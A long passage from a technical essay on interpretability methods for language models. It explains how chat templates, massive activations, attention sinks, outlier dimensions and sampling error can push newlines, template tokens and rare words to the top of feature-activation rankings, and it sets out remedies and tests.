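The template matters more in shorter texts. The conversations in the apology example averaged 500 tokens. The Llama template with one user message and one assistant header would contribute 34 of those, or about 7%. In a collection of prompts with 20 tokens of user text each, the same template would contribute 63% of the tokens the researcher counts. It would also shift the enrichment of every other token type.

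Rankings from web text and from chat logs can therefore disagree without an error in either. If a feature is active on "26" in the date line and almost nowhere else, "26" will rank near the bottom in web text and near the top in a chat log. Using only web text is also a problem, because some features respond mainly to chat markers, which web text rarely contains. *Breaking the Block* measured one feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that averaged 7.12 on the header-start marker, while the next strongest feature there averaged 0.80. To cover both kinds of text, Minder and colleagues collected activations on a mixture of web and chat data.

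Neuronpedia gives two automatic descriptions of another feature in the same Llama model. One is "code", and the other refers to role and header tokens in chats. Two different language models wrote the descriptions by different methods, so they may differ for reasons other than the choice of text. But the page lists The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, as the SAE's dataset and gives the source of the displayed examples only as "various", so readers can't tell how often the feature would fire in ordinary conversations.

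## Why first tokens and delimiters can have unusually large activations

Besides frequency and repeated template text, vector length can put a newline or a start marker at the top of a table of per-token activations. At a few positions, the model's vectors can be a hundred times longer than elsewhere, and a vector that long can produce a large activation on almost any feature, even an unrelated one.

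### Length times cosine

Take a feature whose activation is a dot product, and scale its direction to length one, written $\hat w$. The activation at position $i$ is then

$$h_i \cdot \hat w = \|h_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

where $\|h_i\|$ is the length of the model's vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between that vector and the feature's direction. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so it measures how well the vector matches the feature. The length has nothing to do with the match.

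Suppose the vector at " sorry" has length 20 and a cosine of 0.5 with an apology direction, so its activation is 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the vector at the first newline has length 2,000 and a cosine of 0.01, its activation is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20. The newline's activation is twice as high, even though its vector is nearly perpendicular to the apology direction, at an angle of 89.4 degrees.

Chance alone produces cosines of that size. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A random direction would typically give an activation with a magnitude of around 31 on the vector of length 2,000, but only about 0.3 on the vector of length 20. The sign is also arbitrary, so a token with a very long vector lands near the top of the table for about half of all random directions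 and near the bottom for the rest.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced such long vectors to a few very large coordinates. When they fed short sentences to Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 coordinates in a middle layer were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. They call a coordinate a *massive activation* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. "Activation" here means one coordinate of the vector, not the value of a feature.

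In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations always appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. Over 100 long texts, the two values averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. These two values alone give the vector a length of about 2,970. The median activation magnitude is 0.2, so an ordinary vector in this model should have a length of around 20. The lengths in the apology example are therefore realistic.

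The affected tokens differ between models. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found them on delimiters and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", in Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B also has them on some digits, mainly in dates and years. When it processed a copyright notice for 2024, the token "2" had massive activations and received much of the attention. Part of a date can therefore rank high even when no template repeats it. Llama 3.1 tokenizes years differently, so its date line has to be checked separately.

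Content words can also have massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models.

Instruction tuning mostly preserves this pattern. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral have nearly the same values at the same positions as the base models. In Mixtral 8x7B, however, the newline token loses its massive activations after tuning.

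A few massive activations can distort the mean for a common token type. Suppose 2,000 conversations contain 50,000 double newlines, and the first one in each conversation has an activation of 40 while the others average zero. The mean over all double newlines is 1.6, which might be enough to rank them first in the table, although the other 96% of occurrences together contribute nothing to it.

### Attention sinks

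Massive activations usually occur at *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later positions regardless of the tokens' meaning. In a standard attention head, the weights at each position must add up to one, even when no token is relevant to that head, so some tokens must still receive attention. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onward attention concentrates on the two tokens that have them.

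Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the huge values do by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear. When they set the values to zero, Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the values to their averages changed almost nothing. The model evidently needs the values, but they don't have to vary with the input. They work like a constant that the model stores at a token whose meaning it can do without.

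Not all models need these large activations. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models, setting the activations to zero raised perplexity from 9.07 to over 6,000 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon 7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting them to their average values did little or no harm in nearly every case.

For a token table, how little these activations vary between texts matters more than how large they are. If a feature's activation at the first newline is nearly the same in every text, that activation cannot depend much on what the text is about.

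### The start token can move the effect to another row

Many models expect a special start token in front of the text, but researchers do not always include it. Sun, Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Its presence can change which token has the massive activations:

| Model | Without a start token | With a start token in front | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | first token; first period or newline | same positions | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
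| Mixtral 8x7B | first token, delimiters, some words | some move to the start token | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | none found | present | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B | present, but smaller | present | Owen and colleagues |

The shift is clearest in Mistral 7B. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) gives an example in which the first period had massive activations and the first token did not. Adding the start token at the beginning of the input gave that token massive activations, and the period lost them. When the start token came after the period instead, both had them.

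The period might therefore be at the top of the table for a researcher who omitted the start token but not for one who included it, even if both analysed the same text with the same Mistral model. Gemma models predict text worse without the start token, so omitting it is not a safe way to avoid the problem.

If plain text has no start token, the effect also spreads across the statistics of many tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary entry at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98% of the entries in each model had massive activations there, including 127,956 of the 128,256 in Llama 3 8B. Any word that opens a document can therefore have one extreme activation, which distorts its mean most if the word is rare. In a chat format with a start marker, the marker always occupies the first position.

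### How one early layer produces the large values

Oh and colleagues traced massive activations to the feed-forward block of an early layer (layer 2 in Llama 3 8B). Researchers later confirmed this for more models and explained why massive activations occur at first tokens and delimiters.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe how one or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream. Later blocks add little to those dimensions, so the sum stays nearly constant through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the huge values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Researchers may therefore see the full problem in a middle layer but miss it in the first or last layer.

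For the affected dimensions, the early feed-forward block acts roughly as a squaring device:

$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the vector after the normalisation that the model applies before each block, $s$ is a trigger direction that the affected dimensions share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. The output is proportional to the square of the component along $s$, which is almost zero for most tokens.

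The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear operation to its vector in every prompt. That operation turns the vector toward the trigger direction $s$. Something similar happens with periods and newlines. Their embeddings align with the scaling weights of the normalisation step, so they are unusually large after it, and early attention heads put most of their weight on the delimiter itself, whatever precedes it.

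Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied the same jump in Qwen3 4B, where it occurs in layer 7. The model has no dedicated start token, yet the first token has massive activations in all kinds of input, so a fixed start embedding cannot be the cause. The normalisation step before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and the feed-forward block then produces most of the growth. After that, the vector's length and direction stay nearly the same through the middle layers and across inputs. Attention sinks appear in the layer after the jump.

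The most recent account, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attributes the jump to a single input dimension of the feed-forward block. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is dimension 894. Its value at the first token averages about 8.8, while every other dimension stays below 2 in the paper's example, and the block's output reaches about 400. When the researchers fed the block random vectors, moving the largest value into dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 did not. They found a corresponding dimension in all six models they examined.

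Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption, in the squaring formula of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, that the block's gating function leaves its input almost unchanged. They found this approximately true for only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B. Their own derivation does not need the assumption and still gives an output that grows with the square of the input.

In their final experiment, however, they overwrote dimension 894 at the first token and measured the share of attention that the token received. The share fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 once the value was −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations disappeared. But it stayed near 0.89 for all values from −2.5 upward, including zero. The sink therefore does not require a large value in that dimension, though one may be enough to trigger the effect.

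A sink also doesn't require massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Heavy attention to a newline therefore doesn't prove that its vector is long, so the length has to be measured directly.

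### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Some dimensions have large activations at most positions rather than at a few special tokens. Researchers call these *outlier dimensions*. They distort rankings differently because the size of their activations is related to word frequency.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read a text in both directions. In both, the magnitude of the outlier dimensions correlated with how often the current token appeared in the training data. Disabling dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT reduced its accuracy on a logical inference test from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions made no difference.

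In modern decoder-only models, the evidence suggests that unusually large activations are related to the next token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the token following each of 50,000 100-word Wikipedia passages. They ranked all last-layer values by magnitude and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over the passages fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

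Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia 12B and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B. It also made most models predict a wider range of tokens. In Pythia, the number of different predictions rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and the correlation between a token's frequency in the corpus and how often Pythia predicted it fell from 0.70 to 0.53. With only the outlier dimensions kept, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 passages, and Llama's most common predictions included " in", the comma and a lone space.

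Three models did not fit the pattern. Removing the outlier dimensions hardly affected OPT 13B or Gemma 9B, and Stable 12B lost much of its accuracy but predicted fewer different tokens. BERT predicted frequent tokens more often after Puccetti and colleagues removed its outlier dimensions, the opposite of what happened in most of the newer models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and selection criteria may explain the disagreement.

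A last-layer feature with large weights on these dimensions could activate more strongly on tokens that often come before common words. For example, "of" might rank high because "the" often follows it, regardless of what the feature is supposed to represent.

### Remedies and their costs

Subtracting the average vector of the whole corpus, $\mu$, looks like an obvious fix, but it does not change the order of the means:

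$$(h_i - \mu)\cdot\hat w = h_i\cdot\hat w - \mu\cdot\hat w$$

Every activation shifts by the same amount, so a table sorted by mean, median or maximum stays in the same order. The long vectors also stay long. If one position in 500 has a vector of length 2,970, it contributes only about 6 to the average, and subtracting 6 from 2,970 makes no practical difference. (Subtracting a separate mean for each token type is a different operation with its own problems.)

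Dropping the first position is simple and loses little information in a chat log, where that position normally holds a constant marker. In plain text without a start token, it discards a real word from each document. Dropping the first position also does not remove massive activations on the first newline, later delimiters or digits.

Researchers should also drop the first position before computing the feature's direction. For example, a researcher might compute a difference of means over all token positions, using 100-token texts with the concept and 200-token texts without it. A first-token vector of length 2,970 would add about 30 to the average for texts with the concept and about 15 to the average for texts without it, in the same direction. The difference of 15 is nearly as long as an ordinary vector, so the computed concept direction would partly be a first-token direction. *Reading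 Between The Lines* avoids this by leaving early positions out of the averages.

Reporting the cosine beside the activation shows when an activation is large mainly because the vector is long. Dividing each vector by its length before projecting gives the same information. The model's own normalisation does nearly this, apart from learned weights, and multiplies the result by $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions, the activations in the apology example would become 32 for " sorry" and 0.64 for the newline.

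The drawback of cosines is that they also depend on everything else in the vector. A token with an activation of 10 has a cosine of 0.5 if its vector has length 20, but only 0.25 if other content makes the vector twice as long. Cosines also can't correct a direction that partly represents first tokens, because that direction really does point toward them.

Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of a few extreme occurrences. In the example with 50,000 double newlines, the median would ignore the 2,000 large values. A mean that leaves out the highest and lowest 5% would remove them too, but one that leaves out 1% at each end would remove only 500 and still come to about 1.2. Neither method helps with a start marker whose every occurrence is extreme. For SAE features, the median is zero for any token type with a firing rate below 50%, so it would also hide a real response to a minority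 of occurrences. (SAE features that are active at a large share of positions, known as dense latents, raise separate questions.)

Inspecting the dimensions responsible gives the most specific answer. An activation is a sum of one product per dimension:

$$h_i\cdot\hat w = \sum_{k=1}^{d} h_{i,k}\,\hat w_k$$

A researcher can check whether the largest products cause the newline's high rank by listing them and recomputing the ranking without them. If the high rank disappears, they were the cause. In Llama 2 7B, a direction with a typical weight of 1/64 in each of the two massive dimensions would get about 40 from one and 24 from the other. Depending on the signs, these add up to about 63 or partly cancel to about 16. Both totals are far above the 0.3 or so that a random direction gets from an ordinary vector.

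The outlier dimensions are left out only when computing the score, because setting them to zero inside the running model would ruin many models. The recomputed score measures a slightly different feature, because other tokens may use those dimensions too, especially in the last layer, where outlier dimensions affect most positions. Publishing the rankings with and without them lets readers see how much the results depend on those dimensions.

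## What newlines and template tokens really encode

Frequency, repeated templates and long vectors can all move a newline up a ranking. Leaving newlines, spaces and chat markers out of the analysis would remove many artefacts, but it would also remove real responses, because instruction-tuned models hold some of their information about a conversation at these tokens.

### How a newline can hold information about other words

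Only attention can make the vectors at two double newlines differ. Leaving out normalisation, a single attention head adds this to the vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies from position $j$. For a feature with direction $w$, the head's contribution to the activation is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(W_{OV}x_j)\cdot w$.

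Suppose a paragraph contains the token " sorry", and an attention head at the following newline gives that token 60% of its attention. If the vector the head copies from " sorry" has a component of 5 along an apology direction, the head adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the apology activation at the newline. That contribution would be missing in a paragraph without an apology.

Copying information from earlier text into the vector at a newline can help the model in two ways. First, the model predicts the next token from that vector, and the first word of a new paragraph depends on much of the earlier text. Second, later positions can get the copied information by attending to the newline instead of to each earlier word. In the Llama and Gemma chat formats, the last token before the reply is itself a template newline, so the model predicts the first word of its answer from there.

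Newlines in the shared opening of a template can't do this for the user's words, and newlines with massive activations hardly vary between texts.

### Chat features that fire on template tokens

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It computes one activation per feature, but each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's vector and one for rebuilding the chat model's. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version, using vectors from layer 13 of 26 and 73,728 features. To find the features that matter only to the chat model, they compared the lengths of the two directions:

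$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

If the base direction has length zero, $\Delta$ is 1. Features with $\Delta$ of at least 0.9 counted as chat-only. The older training method, which penalises the size of activations, produced 3,176 of these, but about two thirds failed a further check because they were also present in the base model. The BatchTopK method produced 134, and only one failed the check.

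Among the chat-only features, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, meaning that more than half of their active positions were turn markers, role names and similar tokens. For the set of 134, that would be about 54 features. A token table for any of them would contain mostly template markup.

The features the researchers examined by hand nevertheless responded to content. One feature for questions about the model's own experiences peaked at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 on "When are people scared?", although both questions had the same template. A feature for stereotypes reached 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb. According to the paper, the refusal features fire primarily on the user's message and on template tokens. They also affect behaviour. Adding the direction for harmful requests at the input positions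 made the model first refuse to explain how to make cheese, then give some general information.

Leaving the template out of the training text may make such features harder to find. Minder and colleagues also analysed a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models and layer, but without Gemma's chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own crosscoder of the older type. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons.

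### Restoring the chat model at template tokens only

To measure how much chat behaviour depends on template tokens, Minder and colleagues built a mixture of the two models. At layer 13 they kept the chat model's vectors at template tokens and used the base model's vectors everywhere else. The chat model's remaining layers then processed this mixture. The researchers compared the resulting next-token probabilities $p'$ with those of the unmodified chat model, $p$, on 512 conversations, using the KL divergence:

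$$D = \sum_t p'(t)\,\log\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $D$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens of each reply. The researchers did not measure the first token because a template token directly precedes it, so its divergence would be almost zero by design.

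These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the divergence that results from using base vectors at every position. The paper plots this baseline but prints no value for it. We can estimate it roughly for the first nine tokens, because the text gives other results as percentages of it. Adding the top half of the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in the BatchTopK crosscoder to the base vectors reduced the divergence by 50%, and the paper describes the template-only result as equal to this or slightly better. If 0.507 is about half the baseline, the baseline is about 1.0, or somewhat higher if the template tokens reduced the divergence by more than half.

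A single-turn Gemma prompt has only nine template tokens before the reply, so recovering about half of the early difference from them is a large effect. The paper calls the unrecovered half "non-negligible" and does not determine which positions hold it. Adding back all of the crosscoder's features reduced the divergence by 78% over the first nine tokens but by only 59% over full responses, so the features do not account for all of the divergence either.

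The test also restores whole vectors, so it shows where information matters but not which features carry it. Little in the base model's training would have taught it what chat markers mean, so its vectors there may be poor. Restoring the chat model's vectors could then help partly by making the conversation's format clear, without adding information about the user's request. Restoring vectors at the same number of ordinary words would show how much the result depends on choosing template tokens. Chat markers also caused problems in the paper's Llama experiments, where the researchers replaced several of them with ordinary tokens, such as a double newline, because the embeddings of some markers were very different.

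### Paragraph breaks and the text that follows

The double newline also separates paragraphs in ordinary prose. Researchers can test what information its activations carry there by *patching*, which means copying the activations at one position in a text into another text and seeing what the model then predicts. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues used this method in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* and found that activations at double newlines can transfer significant information about the context of the following paragraph.

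With causal attention, the model can use the earlier text to compute, at a newline, what the next paragraph is likely to be about. An apology feature might therefore be active at a newline because the model is about to write an apology, even though the conversation contains none so far. A researcher who looked only for apologies before the newline would wrongly dismiss the activation as an artefact.

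In human-written text, the activation at a newline can reflect only the paragraph the model expects, which may differ from the one that follows. Patching also copies the whole activation vector, so a successful transfer does not show that any particular feature was responsible.

### The function-token hypothesis

*Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) makes the broader claim that a model gathers what it needs for its next prediction at common tokens in general, not only at newlines. It proposes that these *function tokens* activate the most predictive features from the preceding text, and that content words do so much less.

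One paper defines function tokens by frequency. It takes the most common tokens in a billion-token sample of web text, in order, until they cover 40% of all occurrences, which requires 122 distinct tokens. The set contains the newline, the lone space, all ten digits, and "200" and "201", which begin the years from 2000 to 2019. But it also contains "people", "said" and "first", so in practice the term means little more than "common token".

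Zhang and colleagues ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and recorded which of roughly a million SAE features were active on each token type. These are the shares of features that the most common types reached, each row including the types above it:

| Token types included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| period | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| plus comma and "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
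| plus newline | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| ten most common types | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These shares are high but hard to interpret, because a single active occurrence was enough to link a feature to a token type, and common types have many more chances of such a link. If periods make up 2.3% of tokens, as in the billion-token sample, a feature that fired at just 30 random positions would have a 50% chance of firing on at least one period. Comparing the same number of occurrences of each type would remove this advantage.

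The period's share rises from 23% in layer 9 to 51% in layer 20. Frequency alone cannot explain this, because the period occurs equally often in every layer. The rise could come from attention gathering more context by the middle of the network, or from a difference between the SAEs, since one may activate more features per position than another.

Zhang and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in a case study. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B two prompts that asked for an answer in Chinese and differed only in whether they named the capital of Russia or of the UK. In each prompt, a feature for speaking Chinese and one for the country first became active at the corresponding words, then again at later tokens such as "the" and the newline. The features active at the newline therefore depended on the question.

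The researchers also changed the activation at the prompt's final newline. When asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan". With the Russia feature added at the newline, it answered "Russia", and with the Chinese and UK features added together, it gave the Chinese name for the UK. With the Russia feature added, the model could also name Moscow State University when asked for a university, so the feature did more than force one word.

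This shows that a feature at a newline can control the answer, but not that newlines are special. The model predicts its first word from the position of the final newline, so a strong change to any token in that position could have a similar effect. The choice of features also made success more likely, because Zhang and colleagues started from the vector at the final newline and searched for the smallest set of its strongest features that produced the desired answers.

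They suggest how function tokens could acquire this role in training. In their own 8-billion-parameter model, the average loss for predicting a content token was 4.27 after a function token and 3.08 after another content token. They think the harder predictions push the model to gather more context at function tokens. But part of the gap may simply come from how tokenisers split rare words. The second piece of a split word is a content token that follows a content token, and it is often easy to guess.

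### Features that represent layout itself

Some features respond to newlines themselves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed all newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the correct places with high probability.

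To predict where a newline belongs in text wrapped at a fixed width, a model has to count characters, although its input consists only of token IDs. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last newline, each within its own range. For example, one fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Other features represent the width of the earlier lines. The model combines the character count with the line width to estimate how many characters remain, then compares that with the length of the word it would write next. If the word doesn't fit, features that predict a newline become active.

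Two interventions support this account. In a single early layer, deleting the few dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, the researchers replaced the count with the average values for other lengths, and changing six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

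Layout features would be hard to recognise in a token table. A feature that fires 35 to 55 characters into a line fires on whatever word is there, so its top tokens could look like a random list. A feature that predicts a newline fires on the token before it. Layout features may therefore have no newline among their top tokens, while features for refusal or personal questions have template tokens there. Removing newlines from the input is riskier than omitting their rows from the table, because without them the model has no point from which to count characters, and its activations at the remaining tokens change too.

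Position also matters for *dense latents*, SAE features that are active at more than 10% of positions. Because they fire so often, their enrichment on any token type can be at most 10, and researchers have often suspected that they are by-products of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, but dense latents still appeared when the same number of other directions were removed instead, so they originate in the model's activations.

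Some of these features track position in the text. The researchers measured how each dense direction's value varied with distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the input, over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They counted a feature as a position feature if the absolute rank correlation exceeded 0.4. Features for position within a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model.

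One paragraph feature in layer 5 activated strongly at the beginnings of paragraphs. When the researchers inserted extra newlines only as formatting, its activation pattern did not follow them. The feature apparently tracks where a paragraph begins, which distance from a newline only approximates. Newlines and periods are also hard to separate, since features that correlate with distance from a newline tend to correlate with distance from a period.

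Other dense latents seem to have no fixed topic. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues amplified one latent of the pair at the end of a passage and asked another language model which of the two topics the continuation matched. The judgements were unclear in 4.3% of cases when the example phrases came from the same passage, and in 71.1% when they came from other passages. If such a latent is highly active at newlines, a table that pools many texts averages over unrelated topics, and no single label will fit. The researchers explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

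### Three explanations and their predictions

When a newline or date ranks high for a feature, there are three possibilities:

- The feature represents layout or dates. The high rank is then correct, and any other name for the feature is wrong or incomplete.
- The newline holds the content that the feature represents, either because attention copied it from earlier text or because the model is preparing to write about it.
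- The activation is high for no relevant reason, for example because of massive activations, a repeated template or a chance result from a few occurrences.

They predict different results when the surrounding text changes. For a newline in ordinary text and a feature supposed to represent apology, the predictions are:

| Change | Feature for paragraph breaks | Apology content at the newline | No relevant reason |
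|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the apology before the newline | little change | activation falls | little change |
| Keep the words, but insert the newline in mid-paragraph | activation falls | mostly unchanged if the apology still comes first | unchanged if the token itself is the cause |
| Keep the message, but change the start token or template | little change | little change | may change sharply |

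Removing the apology identifies the second case, but it can't distinguish a layout feature from an artefact, because neither depends on the topic. Changing the layout while keeping the words helps distinguish them. The paragraph feature in layer 5 passed such a test, because it did not activate on newlines that didn't begin a new paragraph.

Changing only the text after a newline should not change the activations at that newline in any of the three cases. Newlines in the shared opening of a template come before the user's apology, so their activations can't depend on it, and including them would make a real effect of the apology look weaker.

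More than one explanation can apply to the same newline. Suppose the apology feature averages 4 at newlines after an apology and 3 at newlines after comparable text without one. Only the difference of 1 is evidence of apology content. The other 3 could come from layout or from an artefact, and a ranking by mean activation would count all 4.

The same logic applies to dates, with different changes to the text. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, active on 0.042% of tokens, that is described as "references to the current date or the word 'today'". This description was generated automatically, and the page shows no activations to check it against. If it is right, the feature should respond to a line that gives today's date, keep responding when the day or month changes, and respond less to the date of a medieval battle. A feature that is high on "Jul" only because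 of where the template puts it would not respond to a current date elsewhere in the conversation. If "Jul" held other content, such as a deadline mentioned earlier, its activation would change when that deadline was removed. In the default Llama 3.1 template, "Jul" can't hold content from the user's messages, because the date line comes before them.

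## How to compute standard errors and count occurrences

Ordinary statistics can show whether a token ranks high only because a few of its occurrences happened to have high activations. The usual standard-error formulas are mostly adequate for rare tokens, but they make the averages for common tokens look far more precise than they are, because many of a common token's thousands of occurrences are near-duplicates.

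### The standard error of a token's mean

Running a model twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. The uncertainty in a token's mean therefore comes from the choice of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as random draws from an endless, unseen population of questions. A token's occurrences allow the same treatment. The researcher has $n$ of them but wants the mean over all the places where the token could appear. The standard error estimates how far the observed mean $m$ typically lies from that long-run mean:

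$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}(a_j - m)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many occurrences.

In the apology example, " sorry" occurs 400 times, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so its standard error is 2.5/√400 = 0.125. The 95% interval is 4.0 ± 1.96 × 0.125, or about 3.8 to 4.2.

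The rare name has two activations, 2 and 10. Their standard deviation is about 5.66, and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives a standard error of 4.0. The multiplier of 1.96 is too small here because a standard deviation estimated from two values is unreliable. Student's t distribution gives larger multipliers for small samples: 12.7 for two occurrences, 4.3 for three and 2.1 for twenty. The interval for the rare name then runs from about −45 to 57, which is so wide that the long-run mean remains almost unknown, even though SAE activations can't be negative. Using 1.96 would give a narrower interval, from −1.8 to 13.8, but intervals built that way from two normally distributed values contain the true mean only about 70% of the time.

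A tiny sample can have a small standard error by chance. With two occurrences, the standard error is half the difference between their activations. If the rare name's activations had been 5.9 and 6.1, its standard error would have been 0.1, smaller than that of " sorry" with 400 occurrences.

For a single occurrence, the formula for $s^2$ divides zero by zero, so the standard error is undefined. In this case, the Python library pandas returns a missing value, while NumPy divides by $n$ by default and returns a standard deviation of zero. A researcher who uses NumPy's default and keeps only tokens with small standard errors will keep every token that occurs once.

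### Why rare tokens fill both ends of a ranking

The formula $s/\sqrt n$ is old, but people have often overlooked it, with serious consequences. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, gives the example of kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, have small populations, and lie in the Midwest, South and West. The low rates are therefore not good evidence that country life is healthy. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths falls in the lowest group, and a single death puts it among the highest.

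The same happened with schools. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, there was almost no relation between size and fifth-grade reading scores, but small schools were overrepresented among both the best and the worst. Six of the 50 schools with the best scores were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, and nine of the 50 worst were among the 50 smallest. Supporters of smaller schools had used results like those for the best schools as evidence.

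Wainer plots cancer rates against county population, and the points form a triangle, widely scattered for small counties and close together for large ones. For a token table, a plot of mean activation against occurrence count, with the count on a log scale, similarly shows how the scatter changes with sample size. A token whose mean is far above those of tokens with similar counts deserves attention, but a rare token with a high mean may not if the means of other rare tokens are just as widely scattered.

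Sorting tokens by their means makes the problem worse because a token can rank high through sampling error as well as a real difference. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.85. Suppose 10,000 token types each have a long-run mean of zero on some probe, a standard deviation of 1 and four occurrences. Each mean then has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest will be around 1.9 rather than 0. With 400 occurrences each, it would be around 0.19. In a real table the counts vary, and most of the tokens that rank high by chance are rare ones.

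This bias remains even when there are real differences between tokens. Among tokens with similar long-run means, sorting puts those with upward errors first, so the mean in the top row tends to be too high. The usual confidence interval does not correct for this because it is calculated as if the researcher had chosen the token before seeing the data. SAE activations are mostly zero with occasional large values, so the highest means can be even more extreme than they would be under a normal distribution.

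### Minimum counts

The simplest remedy is to leave out tokens that occur fewer than some minimum number of times. The table shows the effect of different minimums in a text of one million tokens whose 50,000 types follow Zipf's law. The last column assumes the standard deviation of " sorry".

| Minimum count | Types that remain | Standard error at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 17,500 | 1.12 |
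| 20 | about 4,400 | 0.56 |
| 100 | about 880 | 0.25 |
| 400 | about 220 | 0.125 |

As the middle column shows, a minimum of 100 occurrences excludes more than 98% of the vocabulary, including any rare word that the feature really represents. Low minimums keep those words but do little to narrow the confidence intervals. Ma and colleagues required three occurrences for word pairs and two for triples, and at those counts the t multipliers are still 4.3 and 12.7.

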